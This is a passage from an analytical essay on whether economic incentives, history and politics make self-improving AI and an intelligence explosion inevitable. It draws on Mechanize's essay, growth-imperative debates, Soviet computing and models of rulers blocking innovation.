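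Isolated civilisations provide a better test. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, their ancestors and those of the Aztecs had been apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both peoples had irrigated fields, cities with street grids, money, tax officials and professional armies. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly goes further and claims that technologies appeared on separate continents in roughly the same order, though he admits that this can't be proved indisputably without re-running history. Farming also started in more than one place. Vice's *What it means that humans invented farming twice* describes excavations in Iran which suggest that people in the eastern Fertile Crescent took up farming independently of people further west. The researchers considered farming more or less inevitable once the Ice Age had ended.

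This is good evidence for farming and cities but almost none for computers, because modern experimental science developed in only one network of connected societies. If it had not developed there, perhaps nobody would have built a computer for another ten thousand years. But the science now exists, and the argument for inevitability starts from the present. The accidents that led to it could therefore weaken premise 2 only if a civilisation could lose that science and fail to recover it.

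### The Mechanize essay and its critics

*The future of AI is already written* (2025), by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the bottom. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends with a job advertisement. The company benefits when engineers believe automation is coming anyway, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

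Barnett and colleagues claim that physical constraints and economic incentives lead people to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order". Their evidence comes mostly from simultaneous invention and isolated civilisations. They also point out that technologies tend to arrive soon after their prerequisites. For example, they estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

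The more original part of the essay is a test of which technologies people can hold back. Barnett and colleagues conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers large advantages that come quickly and that nothing else can provide. They accept that regulation has limited nuclear power, but they think this was easy because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams can do the same job. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them. Human cloning does not meet the test because its advantages would take decades or longer to appear. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to meet it because machines could in principle do any task. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person to operate it, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without anyone there.

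Full automation bears on an intelligence explosion because it would include automating the work of AI researchers. But the historical examples give only limited support to the claim that every achievable technology is eventually built. Catholic monarchies tried to control printing, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States restricted strong encryption in the 1990s. All three efforts failed, but each was an attempt to stop other people from getting or freely using a technology that already existed. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons also began after the technology existed. These failures show that a useful technology is hard to contain once somebody has it, but not that its first appearance is impossible to prevent, since nobody tried to do that in any of these cases.

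The test also assumes that whoever builds the technology gets the advantage. A government that expected to lose control of a superintelligent system would have much less reason to build one. It might still build one if it thought the danger was small or feared a rival more.

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, gives the most detailed reply. He has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that serve individual users. He objects that Barnett and colleagues have made their claim unfalsifiable, because they can explain any technology that gets developed by calling its advantages decisive, and any that doesn't by calling them too small or too slow. This is a fair criticism of how they treat past cases, but it applies less to AI, because they have said in advance that its advantages are large enough. A long-lasting refusal to build it would count against their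 claim, although they set no date by which the refusal would have to fail.

Drago mainly argues that people can choose the order in which technologies arrive. Renewable energy was once far too expensive to compete with coal and oil, but governments and investors supported it until it could. The Apollo programme put people on the moon long before any market would have paid for it. He wants engineers to make a similar effort to develop AI that helps workers, such as powerful but narrow scientific tools, before AI that replaces workers becomes dominant.

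These examples count against the claim that the order of technologies is fixed, but not against Bostrom's conjecture, because Bostrom accepts that funding can bring some capabilities forward and claims only that the rest will follow. Drago's proposal challenges premise 3, that economies aim research at replacing labour. If AI systems always needed people to do part of the research, that part would limit the pace of progress. But the better the tools became, the more a company could gain by removing the people who slowed them down. AI that assists people would therefore have to remain competitive at every later level of technology. Drago thinks it could do so for a long time, perhaps for ever, but acknowledges that he can't guarantee it.

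Another objection to the essay is that history depends too much on individuals and single events to follow a fixed course. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and did not report an attack. Had he followed the protocol, there might have been a nuclear war. Many such small differences could add up over centuries and send technology in different directions. This objection to premise 2 is weaker than it sounds, because a single event would only delay AGI unless it permanently closed every route to it. A nuclear war in 1983 would have changed when anyone could build AGI, perhaps by centuries, but survivors could have rebuilt. If individuals matter this much, a small group can also start an intelligence explosion that everyone else has decided against.

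A more promising objection is that humanity may not always be as badly coordinated as it is today. The stream in the essay flows downhill because nobody controls it. A civilisation that could make decisions as a whole might decline to build some technologies it was capable of building. The evidence about past inventions does not contradict this, because it all comes from societies that competed with one another or could not act together. The objection challenges premises 4 and 5 by supposing that competition ends and that the new arrangement lasts. Nobody has yet built such a civilisation, and AI developers may reach an intelligence explosion first, but the essay gives no reason why such a civilisation should be impossible.

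### Two readings of the same history

Much of this disagreement is about how to read the history of technology. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who don't. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, regard the transformation as certain, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, consider it only likely. Weak skeptics make long-range forecasts but expect progress to slow, and strong skeptics reject such forecasts altogether.

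Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis used some of the same data and reached opposite conclusions. They agree that a single technology usually follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as it reaches its limits. Kurzweil thinks each technology gives way to another with a steeper curve, so progress as a whole is exponential. Modis thinks progress as a whole also follows an S-curve, and that the world is somewhere in the middle of it. The early part of an S-curve is nearly identical to an exponential curve, so it is hard to tell from past data which of them is right.

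Forecasts of accelerating growth and forecasts of leveling off have both gone wrong. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production and predicted that progress would become a vertical line by 2025. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of the population. Internet use is now around 92 percent in the United States.

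Premise 2 could be true even if Kurzweil is wrong. Steady or even slowing progress would be enough, as long as it eventually passed the level at which AI can do AI research. An S-curve would refute the premise only if it levelled off below that point. AI systems already do part of the research at the companies that build them, so the levelling off would probably have to begin soon.

Fisher and Severini also argue that belief in inevitability reinforces itself. Companies and governments that expect somebody to build AGI race to be first, which makes AGI more likely. This is a good reason to doubt that the present pace of AI development was inevitable. If fewer people expected AGI, less money would be spent on it and it would probably arrive later. But this would only delay AGI, unless interest stayed low permanently and other research never made AGI cheap enough for a few enthusiasts to build.

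### Having a capability without using it

Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that people will obtain capabilities, not that they will use them. Drago's best example is the wheel. For centuries, the peoples of ancient Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never on carts. They did not lack roads, since the Maya built raised causeways up to twelve feet wide, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians think that wheels were of little use without animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

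Self-improving AI would be harder to leave unused than the wheel. People could see what a wheel does from a toy, but finding out whether an AI system can do AI research without help requires giving it some to do. A careful developer could limit the test to a few small experiments, but testing the capability would still differ from using it mostly in how much computing power the system gets and how long it runs.

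The number of groups that have the capability also matters. A state that securely held the only working system could decide alone whether to switch it on. If thousands of groups could each build one, the capability would stay unused only if all of them held back, and general progress in computing would keep increasing the number of groups able to build it.

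## Why economies that depend on growth work towards machine intelligence

Groups that can build self-improving AI also need a reason to do it. According to premise 3, economies give them one by keeping research going and directing it at replacing labour. For market economies these are two separate claims, because firms could try to replace workers in an economy that did not grow, and an economy could grow without its inventors trying to replace anyone.

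### Why it pays to replace workers

Pay is the largest cost of production in a rich economy. In *Credit creation and the ‘growth imperative’*, Jackson and Victor (2015) put labour's share of national income at around 60 percent, which they consider typical of Canada and Britain. Machines that did a tenth of all work at half the cost would therefore save about 3 percent of national income.

Whether a firm buys such machines depends on what else it could buy. Suppose it employs ten clerks. It can pay $5,000 a year per clerk for a tool that lets each do 25 percent more work, so that eight can do the work of ten. Or it can pay $45,000 a year each for machines that do a clerk's whole job.

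| Pay per clerk | Ten clerks | Eight clerks with the tool | Ten machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $400,000 | $360,000 | $450,000 |
| $60,000 | $600,000 | $520,000 | $450,000 |

The tool is the cheapest option when clerks earn $40,000, and the machines are the cheapest when clerks earn $60,000. The two options cost the same at a wage of $51,250. Even if the firm chooses the tool, two clerks lose their jobs unless the firm has 25 percent more work to do.

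An inventor deciding which of the two to develop faces a clearer choice. If clerks earn $60,000 a year, the firm would pay up to $600,000 a year for machines that replace all ten. It would pay at most $120,000 a year for the tool, which saves the wages of two. These figures assume a fixed amount of work. A tool that let clerks offer customers something new could be worth more than their whole wage bill.

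Profit steers invention towards saving whatever is scarce or expensive, which economists call directed technical change. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) uses this idea to explain why a large rise in wages, like the one in continental Europe in the 1970s, may lead to technology that favours capital over labour. The size of the market also matters, because an invention that suits millions of workers can earn more than one that suits thousands. The paper applies the theory to explain why new technology favoured unskilled workers in the early industrial revolution and skilled workers in the late twentieth century.

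There is good evidence that wages influence invention in this way, at least for machinery. Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, used keywords such as "robot" to identify the kinds of machinery patent that involve automation, and followed 3,236 firms from 1997 to 2011. Machine makers sell to many countries, so their incentive to invent automation depends on what their customers pay workers. When low-skill wages in a firm's markets rose by 1 percent, the firm produced 2 to 5 percent more automation inventions, but the rise had no effect on its other machinery inventions.

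Cheaper labour had the opposite effect. Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 lowered labour costs, especially for low-skill workers, and foreign firms with more exposure to Germany then produced fewer automation inventions. Effects on invention can last longer than effects on what firms buy because, as Hémous and colleagues point out, inventions can build on one another, while a burst of buying ends once every firm has the machine.

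Firms also automate when labour costs are not rising. *Back to the Surplus* (2022) describes how firms adopted labour-replacing technology faster as labour costs rose after 1964. It also describes a strong revival in adoption in the 2000s, when labour's share of income was falling. Better technology or tax cuts for capital probably caused this revival. In the example of the clerks, making the machine cheaper has the same effect as raising their pay.

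Automation could weaken the incentive to automate further if displaced workers push wages down. In the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), labour earns more than capital only while enough tasks remain that machines can't do. Once too few are left, the two earn the same, and a firm gains nothing from replacing another worker with a machine. But this happens only after a great deal of automation. If some tasks still need people, enough further investment in machines makes labour scarce again and restores the incentive.

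### Why research is the most valuable work to automate

Replacing clerks with machines makes an economy richer once, but under standard growth theory, output can keep rising over the long run only if technology keeps improving. *Fear of stagnation?* (Richters and Siemoneit, 2017) explains this theory and also describes a minority view that energy accounts for most of the growth economists usually credit to technology. On that view, the economy still moves towards automation, because firms keep replacing expensive workers with machines that run on cheap energy.

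New ideas now take much more research effort to find. Bloom and colleagues measured American research effort by dividing spending on research, software and other creative work by the earnings of highly educated men. Since the 1930s, effort has risen 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The extra effort made up for most of this decline, so the economy's productivity growth slowed by a factor of less than two. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields, and it fell at more than 85 percent of the companies they studied. The blog Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up with similar results outside the United States.

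Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is an odd baseline. Chips are now millions of times denser than in the early 1970s, so it is unsurprising that doubling their density again takes many more people. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder", but it doesn't reduce the amount of research needed. To keep growing by 2 percent a year, an economy has to pay for improvements that get larger every year.

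If all researchers are people, research effort can't grow by 4.3 percent a year forever. If one worker in a hundred does research and the workforce stops growing, then at that rate every worker would be a researcher after about 110 years. Research effort would stop rising, and technological growth would fall towards zero. Machines that do research would remove this limit, because AI computing capacity is growing far faster than the number of human researchers.

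Automating research could bring very large economic gains. If it raised economic growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the economy would be about 3 percent larger after three years than it would otherwise have been, and 64 percent larger after fifty. The gain after three years would already match the saving from machines that do a tenth of all work at half the cost. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, summarises a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which income becomes infinite in a finite time if AI automates the production of ideas. No real economy could get that far, but automating research could fall far short of that and still be worth more than automating almost any other occupation.

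Most of this gain would go to society as a whole, but a company cares about the part it can keep. Researchers' salaries also might not encourage automation at all, because researchers are highly skilled. Hémous and colleagues found that higher pay for skilled workers reduced automation inventions by about as much as higher pay for low-skill workers increased them, probably because firms need skilled people to work with the machines. But the finding comes from machinery patents up to 2011, and those machines could not do research. According to a press release on the science news service idw, the team wants more research on how high-skill wages affect newer technologies such as AI.

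AI companies' spending on automating their own research is more direct evidence. In the OpenAI chart that Willison described, the median researcher was spending about $600 a day on coding agents by late August 2026. Over 250 working days that comes to $150,000, as much as many companies pay an engineer. METR's figure of $2,500 for 16 hours of human work works out to about $156 an hour, so the agents pay for themselves if they save a researcher just under four hours a day. Nobody outside the company knows whether they do, but OpenAI evidently thinks the spending is worthwhile.

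### Whether a market economy has to grow

Some writers believe that a market economy has to grow. If they are right, a society could not stop paying for new technology without wrecking its economy. Richters and Siemoneit describe this growth imperative as a built-in mechanism that makes an economy grow to avoid crises, whatever the people in it want. The main candidates for the mechanism are debt, profit and employment.

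Borrowers can pay interest without economic growth if lenders spend the interest they receive. If a farmer pays a banker $50 in interest and the banker spends it on food, the farmer can earn the same $50 back and use it for next year's payment. The writer Richard Douthwaite concluded instead that the economy must grow continuously or collapse. Banks create money by lending it, and borrowers owe more than they borrowed, so he thought they could not pay the interest without growth.

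Jackson and Victor built a model to test whether this works for a whole economy. The model tracks every payment, so that one person's spending is always another's income and every financial asset is somebody else's debt. Firms owe the banks $3 trillion at 5 percent interest, which costs them $150 billion a year. The banks pass their profits on to households, and households spend most of their income on what the firms produce. Firms invest $400 billion a year, just enough to replace worn-out equipment. Output stayed at $2 trillion a year, and the result held for loan interest rates from 0 to 15 percent.

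They then disturbed the economy to see whether it would recover. When consumer spending varied at random by up to 2.5 percent, growth fluctuated around zero. After a temporary 5 percent fall in spending, output gradually settled down, but it collapsed if the government insisted on balancing its budget afterward. If firms reacted more strongly to changes in demand, the swings kept getting bigger, but the government could calm them by spending more in downturns and less in booms. Jackson and Victor could also bring growth down from 2 percent a year to zero without crashing the economy.

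The model leaves out prices, population growth and house-price booms, and it assumes balanced trade, so a real economy might be much less stable. But Douthwaite's argument implies that a stationary economy with interest is impossible, and one consistent example refutes that. The economist Mathias Binswanger has a better version of the argument, in which banks must keep part of their profits as capital, which takes money out of circulation. Jackson and Victor included capital requirements and still found no need for growth. Richters and Siemoneit add that the banks in Binswanger's models keep building up capital even when their lending is constant, with no theoretical reason to do so.

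Richters and Siemoneit note that a stationary state is impossible if savers choose to pile up money without limit. Savers have to spend enough of their income and wealth for borrowers to earn the money back, but nothing in the monetary system stops them from spending that much.

The argument from profit is flawed because a firm can make money without getting bigger. A bakery can earn its owner $100,000 a year for decades without growing, as long as the owner spends it all. The economist Philip Lawn therefore thinks the rule of the market is "profit or die", not "grow or die". This is convincing if technology doesn't change, but a baker who has spent all the profits may have no money for a better oven when a competitor starts using one. Joseph Schumpeter thought that this kind of competition threatened the existence of firms. Richters and Siemoneit agree, and conclude that few firms can survive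 for long without growing when new technology keeps arriving.

The strongest argument is about employment. If workers produce 2 percent more per hour each year and total output stays the same, employers need about 18 percent fewer hours of work after ten years. Unless everyone works a shorter week, unemployment rises, and governments collect less tax and pay more in benefits. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment made up just over 67 percent of US government revenue in 2024.

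Richters and Siemoneit think states depend on full employment, and on growth only because it seems to be the one feasible way to achieve it. *The Structure Agency Relation of Growth Imperative Hypotheses in a Credit Economy* similarly argues that a political growth imperative arises when growth is too slow to employ everyone. This puts strong pressure on politicians, but a society could relieve it by sharing out work differently.

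Until then, the usual remedy makes the problem worse. Governments subsidise new technology to create growth and jobs. A new robot creates jobs at the company that makes it, but the companies that buy it can then employ fewer workers. The next round of job losses gives the government another reason to subsidise technology.

### Growth, profit and rivalry

Firms would want to replace workers even if the economy didn't need to grow. In Jackson and Victor's stationary economy, firms pay $960 billion a year in wages. A firm that can use machines for a fifth of its work at half the cost still cuts its labour costs by a tenth. It might not even have to invest more than it already does, because firms in this economy replace one-fifteenth of their equipment every year and can choose new machines that need fewer people. Jackson and Victor list the pursuit of higher labour productivity as an incentive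 that has nothing to do with interest.

Profit is therefore enough to make firms want automation, and competition makes it hard to refuse. An owner who would rather keep the staff can do so only until customers leave for a cheaper rival. Over time, firms that grow faster displace the others, whatever their owners intend.

Governments face rivals too. Richters and Siemoneit describe how Western governments in the 1950s saw growth as an "expand-or-die" race with the Soviet Union. Governments now compete for investment by keeping taxes low and supporting high technology, partly because they fear falling behind.

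Growth mostly affects the scale and speed of work towards machine intelligence. A growing economy has more capital to invest, larger markets for new inventions and more tax revenue for research. Without growth, competing firms would probably develop machine intelligence later, but they would still have a reason to develop it. Giving the firms to their workers would not remove that reason, because workers who own a machine that does their jobs can keep its earnings without working. Central planning might weaken the incentive more, since a planner need not let a factory keep what it saves on wages.

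### What could turn research in another direction

Markets underfund basic research because a company that discovers a general principle can rarely charge everyone who uses it. If self-improving AI requires such a discovery, profit alone might not produce it. But governments pay for a lot of basic research, and underfunding mainly causes delay, as in the earlier example of a world that halves its research effort. A company that automates its own research can also keep the results secret and use them in its next product.

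Governments could also favour AI that assists workers. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson call for "machine usefulness", which Carvalho describes as developing AI to make people more productive. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has argued for a similar shift. Governments could start with taxes. Dorrell cites Acemoglu's estimate that American taxes add around 25 percent to the cost of labour but only 5 percent to the cost of equipment and software.

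A gap that large can decide which technology a firm buys. Suppose the ten clerks from the earlier example each earn $45,000. Without taxes, eight clerks with the tool cost $400,000 and ten machines cost $450,000, so the firm keeps eight clerks. With the American taxes, the eight clerks and their tools cost $492,000 and the machines cost $472,500, so the firm replaces all ten clerks with machines. If the government taxed labour and machines at the same rate, the firm would keep eight clerks.

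Acemoglu is therefore right that policy can change the direction of technology, but it is harder to see how the change would last. If the machine in this example became 10 percent cheaper each year, it would overtake the tool in a little over a year, even with equal taxes. The tool would probably improve too, but as long as it needs a person to use it, its total cost includes that person's pay. The machine's cost has no such minimum, so the government would have to keep raising the tax on machines for the tool to stay competitive.

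Dorrell describes a study in which researchers at the International Monetary Fund calculated that a 15 percent tax on capital income in Britain would cost households more than twice what it raised. Owners can also move their capital abroad to avoid such taxes. Carvalho explores a scenario in which governments instead give AI companies their own, more permissive rules, because they badly need growth and fear foreign competition.

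Law and custom can also block things that are profitable. The United States abolished slavery while it was still making slave owners rich. Dorrell describes how American screenwriters won limits on AI in scriptwriting after a strike of nearly five months in 2023. The following year, dockworkers demanded a complete ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries, but won only protection against fully automated equipment. The economist Daniel Susskind thinks people may prefer human teachers and psychologists, and may feel a moral obligation to keep a human involved in medicine and politics. He accepts that these limits could shift as AI improves.

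Most of these limits protect jobs that the public can see, held by people who want to keep them. But customers don't care whether a person or a machine debugged an AI model's training code, and AI researchers are often trying to automate their own work. A society could keep its human teachers, doctors and screenwriters and still end up with fully automated AI research.

Slavery is a better precedent, because abolition outlawed the practice itself. A similar law against automated AI research would end legal profit from it. But the research would still be valuable to anyone who could do it in secret or in another country, and it would become cheaper as computers improved. The law would therefore need enforcing for as long as people wanted to avoid an intelligence explosion.

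## Whether planned economies and authoritarian states would hold back

A firm in a market economy keeps the wages it saves by replacing a worker, but a state factory usually doesn't. Suppose a state factory has 100 workers and a target of 1,000 tonnes a year. A new machine would let 80 workers meet the target, but production would have to stop for a month while engineers installed it. The manager would probably miss this year's target and lose a bonus. Next year the planners would cut the factory's wage budget by a fifth or raise its target to 1,250 tonnes. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The manager is better off keeping twenty spare workers in case something goes wrong.

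The planners would want the machine, because they could send the twenty workers to another factory. Planning therefore moves the incentive to replace labour from factory managers to the people who run the country. Premise 3 depends on whether those people want machine intelligence and can get everyone below them to build it. The Soviet Union is the best historical test, because its scientists proposed to automate much of the planners' own work.

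### From "pseudo-science" to "machines of communism"

Sergei Lebedev's group in Kiev completed the first electronic computer in continental Europe in 1950. Within a few years, according to T-invariant (2023), the Soviet Union had several models of its own, some in serial production.

The Soviet authorities were much less friendly to cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed in 1948. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) describes how the Soviet press of the early 1950s attacked it as "a modish pseudo-science". Critics claimed that its supporters wanted to replace striking workers with obedient machines, and soldiers with "indifferent metallic monsters". These critics, who had a dictatorship behind them, were objecting to the same incentive that premise 3 describes.

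The objection lasted only a few years and never applied to the armed forces. *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch, 2015) explains that military computing continued throughout the campaign. After Stalin died, scientists rehabilitated cybernetics and used its name to protect fields he had suppressed, including genetics. In 1961 the Communist Party's new programme promised to use computers widely in industry, planning and research, and the popular press began to call them "machines of communism". In about a decade, the government had gone from condemning the technology to promoting it, without changing its economic system.

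### The network that the ministries stopped

Soviet planners had to match the output of every factory to the needs of every other, and they could not process the information by hand. Anatoly Kitov, a colonel who specialised in military computing, proposed a network of computer centres that would serve the armed forces in wartime and work on economic problems in peacetime. The military refused to mix the two functions, according to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*.

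Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, then developed a much larger plan called OGAS, the All-State Automated System. According to New East Digital Archive, it was to have about 20,000 mainframe computers, linked to Moscow through regional centres. It would have collected data from the whole economy and helped to plan it. OGAS shows how a planned economy reacted to a proposal to hand a large share of its administrative work to machines, although it was not an AI project and no part of it would have improved itself.

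The top leadership was interested in the plan, especially after it learned of ARPANET, the American military research network that grew into the internet. But TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* names the ministries, the Central Statistical Administration and the State Planning Committee as the plan's main opponents, and says the two agencies feared losing influence. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, also saw the plan as a threat to his ministry. In October 1970 the leadership turned down Glushkov's request for funding, and the following year's Party congress endorsed only local information systems.

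Factory managers had their own reasons to resist a national network, which would have revealed their spare workers to planners. A declassified CIA report on Soviet management systems predicted that managers would oppose tightly integrated computing because it "leaves little room for error or obfuscation".

*The Soviet Internet* (Peters, 2016) argues that infighting and unregulated competition between institutions held the technology back. ARPANET, by contrast, had steady government funding and researchers who cooperated. Peters jokes in the introduction (excerpted in e-flux) that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists". A nominally planned economy can therefore still be full of competing institutions.

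### Weak capacity or lack of desire

The Soviet Union failed to build some things because it couldn't and others because it didn't want to. Its capacity was weak. In 1970 it had about 5,500 working computers, while the United States had 62,500. The Moscow institute that was supposed to design the economic network opened in 1963 but got its first computer in 1967. It had no building of its own, so it installed the machine in a local high school. Its first network consisted of two computers. When Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's former science adviser, toured the country in 1964, the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

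But Peters rejects technological backwardness as the explanation, because the Soviet military had networks that worked. The civilian shortage resulted partly from a choice about who got the money. Baltic Worlds reports that when the institute's economists asked the Defence Ministry to share its network, the ministry bluntly replied that it already got all the money it asked for, the economists got nothing, and if the two cooperated, neither would get any.

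*Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (Malinovsky, 2010) shows what Soviet engineers could do when officials let them. Boris Malinovsky and Glushkov proposed the Dnepr, a transistor computer for controlling industrial processes, in June 1958 and had it in serial production by July 1961, about the same time as an equivalent American machine. They adapted it to steel casting and soda production. Glushkov regarded his later Mir computers, which could solve integrals symbolically, as a step towards AI. He also calculated that his "organizational efficiency" was four percent, because he had to speak to twenty-five officials before the government would consider a problem.

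At the end of the 1960s the Soviet government chose to base its main computer line, the ES series, on the design of IBM's System/360. This gave it access to a large amount of existing software. But IBM had announced the System/360 in 1964 and the first Soviet versions appeared in the early 1970s, so the copies were behind from the start. A planned economy that copies its rivals will reach an intelligence explosion late, but its government will still want to reach it. If every country had a planned economy, there would be nobody to copy, and progress would depend on engineers like Glushkov getting past the twenty-five officials.

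Neither problem looks permanent. Computing gets cheaper, and a modern laptop can do more calculations per second than all 20,000 of Glushkov's mainframes could have done together. OGAS needed the cooperation of every ministry, so any of them could obstruct it. Automating AI research needs far less cooperation, and one laboratory with a powerful patron and enough chips might be able to do it. The Soviet Union was good at projects of that kind, and it tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and put a man in orbit in 1961. The failure of OGAS is therefore weak evidence that a planned economy would also fail to build self-improving AI.

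American officials drew almost the opposite conclusion. In 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to Kennedy, warned that the Soviet Union might have factories run by "self-teaching computers" by 1970, and that if America kept neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". A panel of experts later dismissed the CIA's account as a fairy story. American AI research received generous military funding from 1963 anyway, though nobody has shown that the scare caused this.

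### When a ruler would block machine intelligence

The Soviet ministries blocked a technology that threatened them, and rulers can have the same motive. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) modelled why a ruler might turn down an innovation that would make the country richer. Innovation often erodes the advantages that keep a ruler in power, which makes a successful challenge more likely. They call this the "political replacement effect", and the ruler has to weigh it against the extra income a richer country would provide.

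Their main result is that rulers block innovation when they are somewhat secure, but not secure enough to survive the change, because they have the most to lose. A ruler who faces strong competition might well lose power anyway, so innovation adds little danger. A firmly entrenched ruler will stay in power either way and may as well collect the extra income.

In an invented example, power is worth 100 a year to a ruler without the innovation and 120 with it. A ruler with no advantage over challengers has a 50 percent chance of staying in power. Each point of advantage raises that chance by one percentage point, up to 100 percent. The innovation halves the ruler's advantage.

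| Ruler's advantage | Chance of staying: without / with innovation | Expected income: without / with innovation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 54% / 52% | 54 / 62 | Adopt |
| 40 points | 90% / 70% | 90 / 84 | Block |
| 100 points | 100% / 100% | 100 / 120 | Adopt |

Whether a ruler blocks an innovation also depends on external threats and on how much income the ruler would lose if deposed. If deposed rulers could keep a quarter of their income, the ruler with 40 points would narrowly prefer to adopt the innovation. If blocking brought a 10 percent chance of conquest, the expected income from it would fall from 90 to 81, and adopting would again be better. Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to help explain why Britain and Germany industrialised in the nineteenth century while landed elites in Russia and Austria-Hungary held industry back.

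AI could strengthen or weaken a ruler's hold on power. Dictators depend on officials, soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or join a coup. AI that did these people's jobs reliably would make a dictator safer. If AI raised the middle ruler's chance of staying in power from 90 to 95 percent, building it would make the ruler both safer and richer, with an expected income of 114, compared with 90 from blocking it.

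A loyal army and a good secret police give a ruler an advantage over human challengers, but that advantage might not help at all against a superintelligent AI system that could unseat the ruler. If the innovation wiped out the advantage, every ruler in the table would have a 50 percent chance of staying in power and an expected income of 60. The middle ruler would still block it, and the entrenched ruler now would too. Only the weakest would go ahead, because 60 is still better than 54. The result that entrenched rulers don't block innovation therefore holds only if the innovation leaves them most of their advantage.

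This is the best argument that an authoritarian state might hold back, but it requires the ruler both to believe that the danger is real and to be safe from other countries. The people building the system have a strong incentive to tell the ruler that they can control it. In the example, even the entrenched ruler would take the gamble if refusing meant more than a 40 percent chance of conquest.

A ruler who replaces employees with AI also has to know where to stop. Those he would most like to replace include censors, weapons engineers and intelligence analysts, and a system that could do all their jobs would probably be close to one that could do AI research. If he fears AI that can do AI research, he has to stop before reaching a level of capability that nobody knows how to measure in advance. His safest policy would be to stop well short of it, but then he would have to keep some officials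 he could have replaced, and he would be tempted to go a little further with each new model.

### Cardwell's law and the single state

People who are not rulers can also block innovation. The economic historian Joel Mokyr found in *Technological Inertia in Economic History* (1992) that resistance usually works outside the market. A weaver who can't compete with a power loom on price can still break it or ask the government to ban it. *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress* (Mokyr, 1994) models how groups that resist innovation try to manipulate the political system to suppress successful inventions.

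This could explain a pattern that the historian Donald Cardwell noticed. According to SKMurphy's *Joel Mokyr on Creative Forces and Cardwell’s Law* (2012), Cardwell's law is that every society, "when left on its own", will be technologically creative for only short periods. Each wave of invention creates people who make their living from it and so have a reason to resist the next wave, and eventually they are strong enough to block it.

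Europe as a whole escaped this because its states competed with one another. If one government suppressed an invention, a rival could adopt it. A thinker in trouble at home could move abroad, as Thomas Hobbes did before writing *Leviathan* in Paris. Governments that gave in to their guilds and censors risked falling behind their neighbours, which weakened both groups across Europe.

The more states there are, the more often at least one of them is creative. If each state is creative 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least one of ten states will be creative 65 percent of the time, and at least one of thirty 96 percent of the time. States that copy one another are not independent, so the true effect is probably smaller, but copying also spreads what the creative states invent.

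A world with only one state would therefore develop technology much more slowly. If its creative periods kept returning and its knowledge survived between them, this would only delay an intelligence explosion. A discovery that takes fifty years of continuous creativity would take about five hundred. To avoid an intelligence explosion altogether, the stagnation would have to be permanent. Like Bostrom's singleton, and unlike every society that Cardwell studied, a single state would have no outside competitor, so the groups that captured it might never lose power.

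Such a state might not have to control many people to stop innovation. Mokyr argues in *Bottom-up or top-down* that ordinary people could sometimes overthrow a ruler but had little to do with intellectual innovation, which came mostly from a small elite. But interest groups block what threatens them, and self-improving AI might first appear as a tool that the groups in charge want. The entrenched rulers in Acemoglu and Robinson's model also have no reason to block an innovation that leaves them secure. So unification makes permanent stagnation possible without making it likely, and it would have to happen before self-improving AI is built. It is also unclear whether any world government could last long enough.

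### What China's government wants from AI

China combines one-party rule and five-year plans with private technology companies that compete fiercely. In the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the State Council, China's cabinet, aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It called AI a new focus of international competition. It also expected the technology to help the authorities detect changes in the public mood, and considered AI irreplaceable for keeping society stable. Acemoglu and Robinson's framework includes both motives, with international competition as an external threat and social stability as a gain in the ruler's security.

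Later plans are broader. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making committee, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence", a Chinese term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 target more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. They list science first among the fields to transform. The Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, published in October 2025, also call for AI to lead a change in how research is done.

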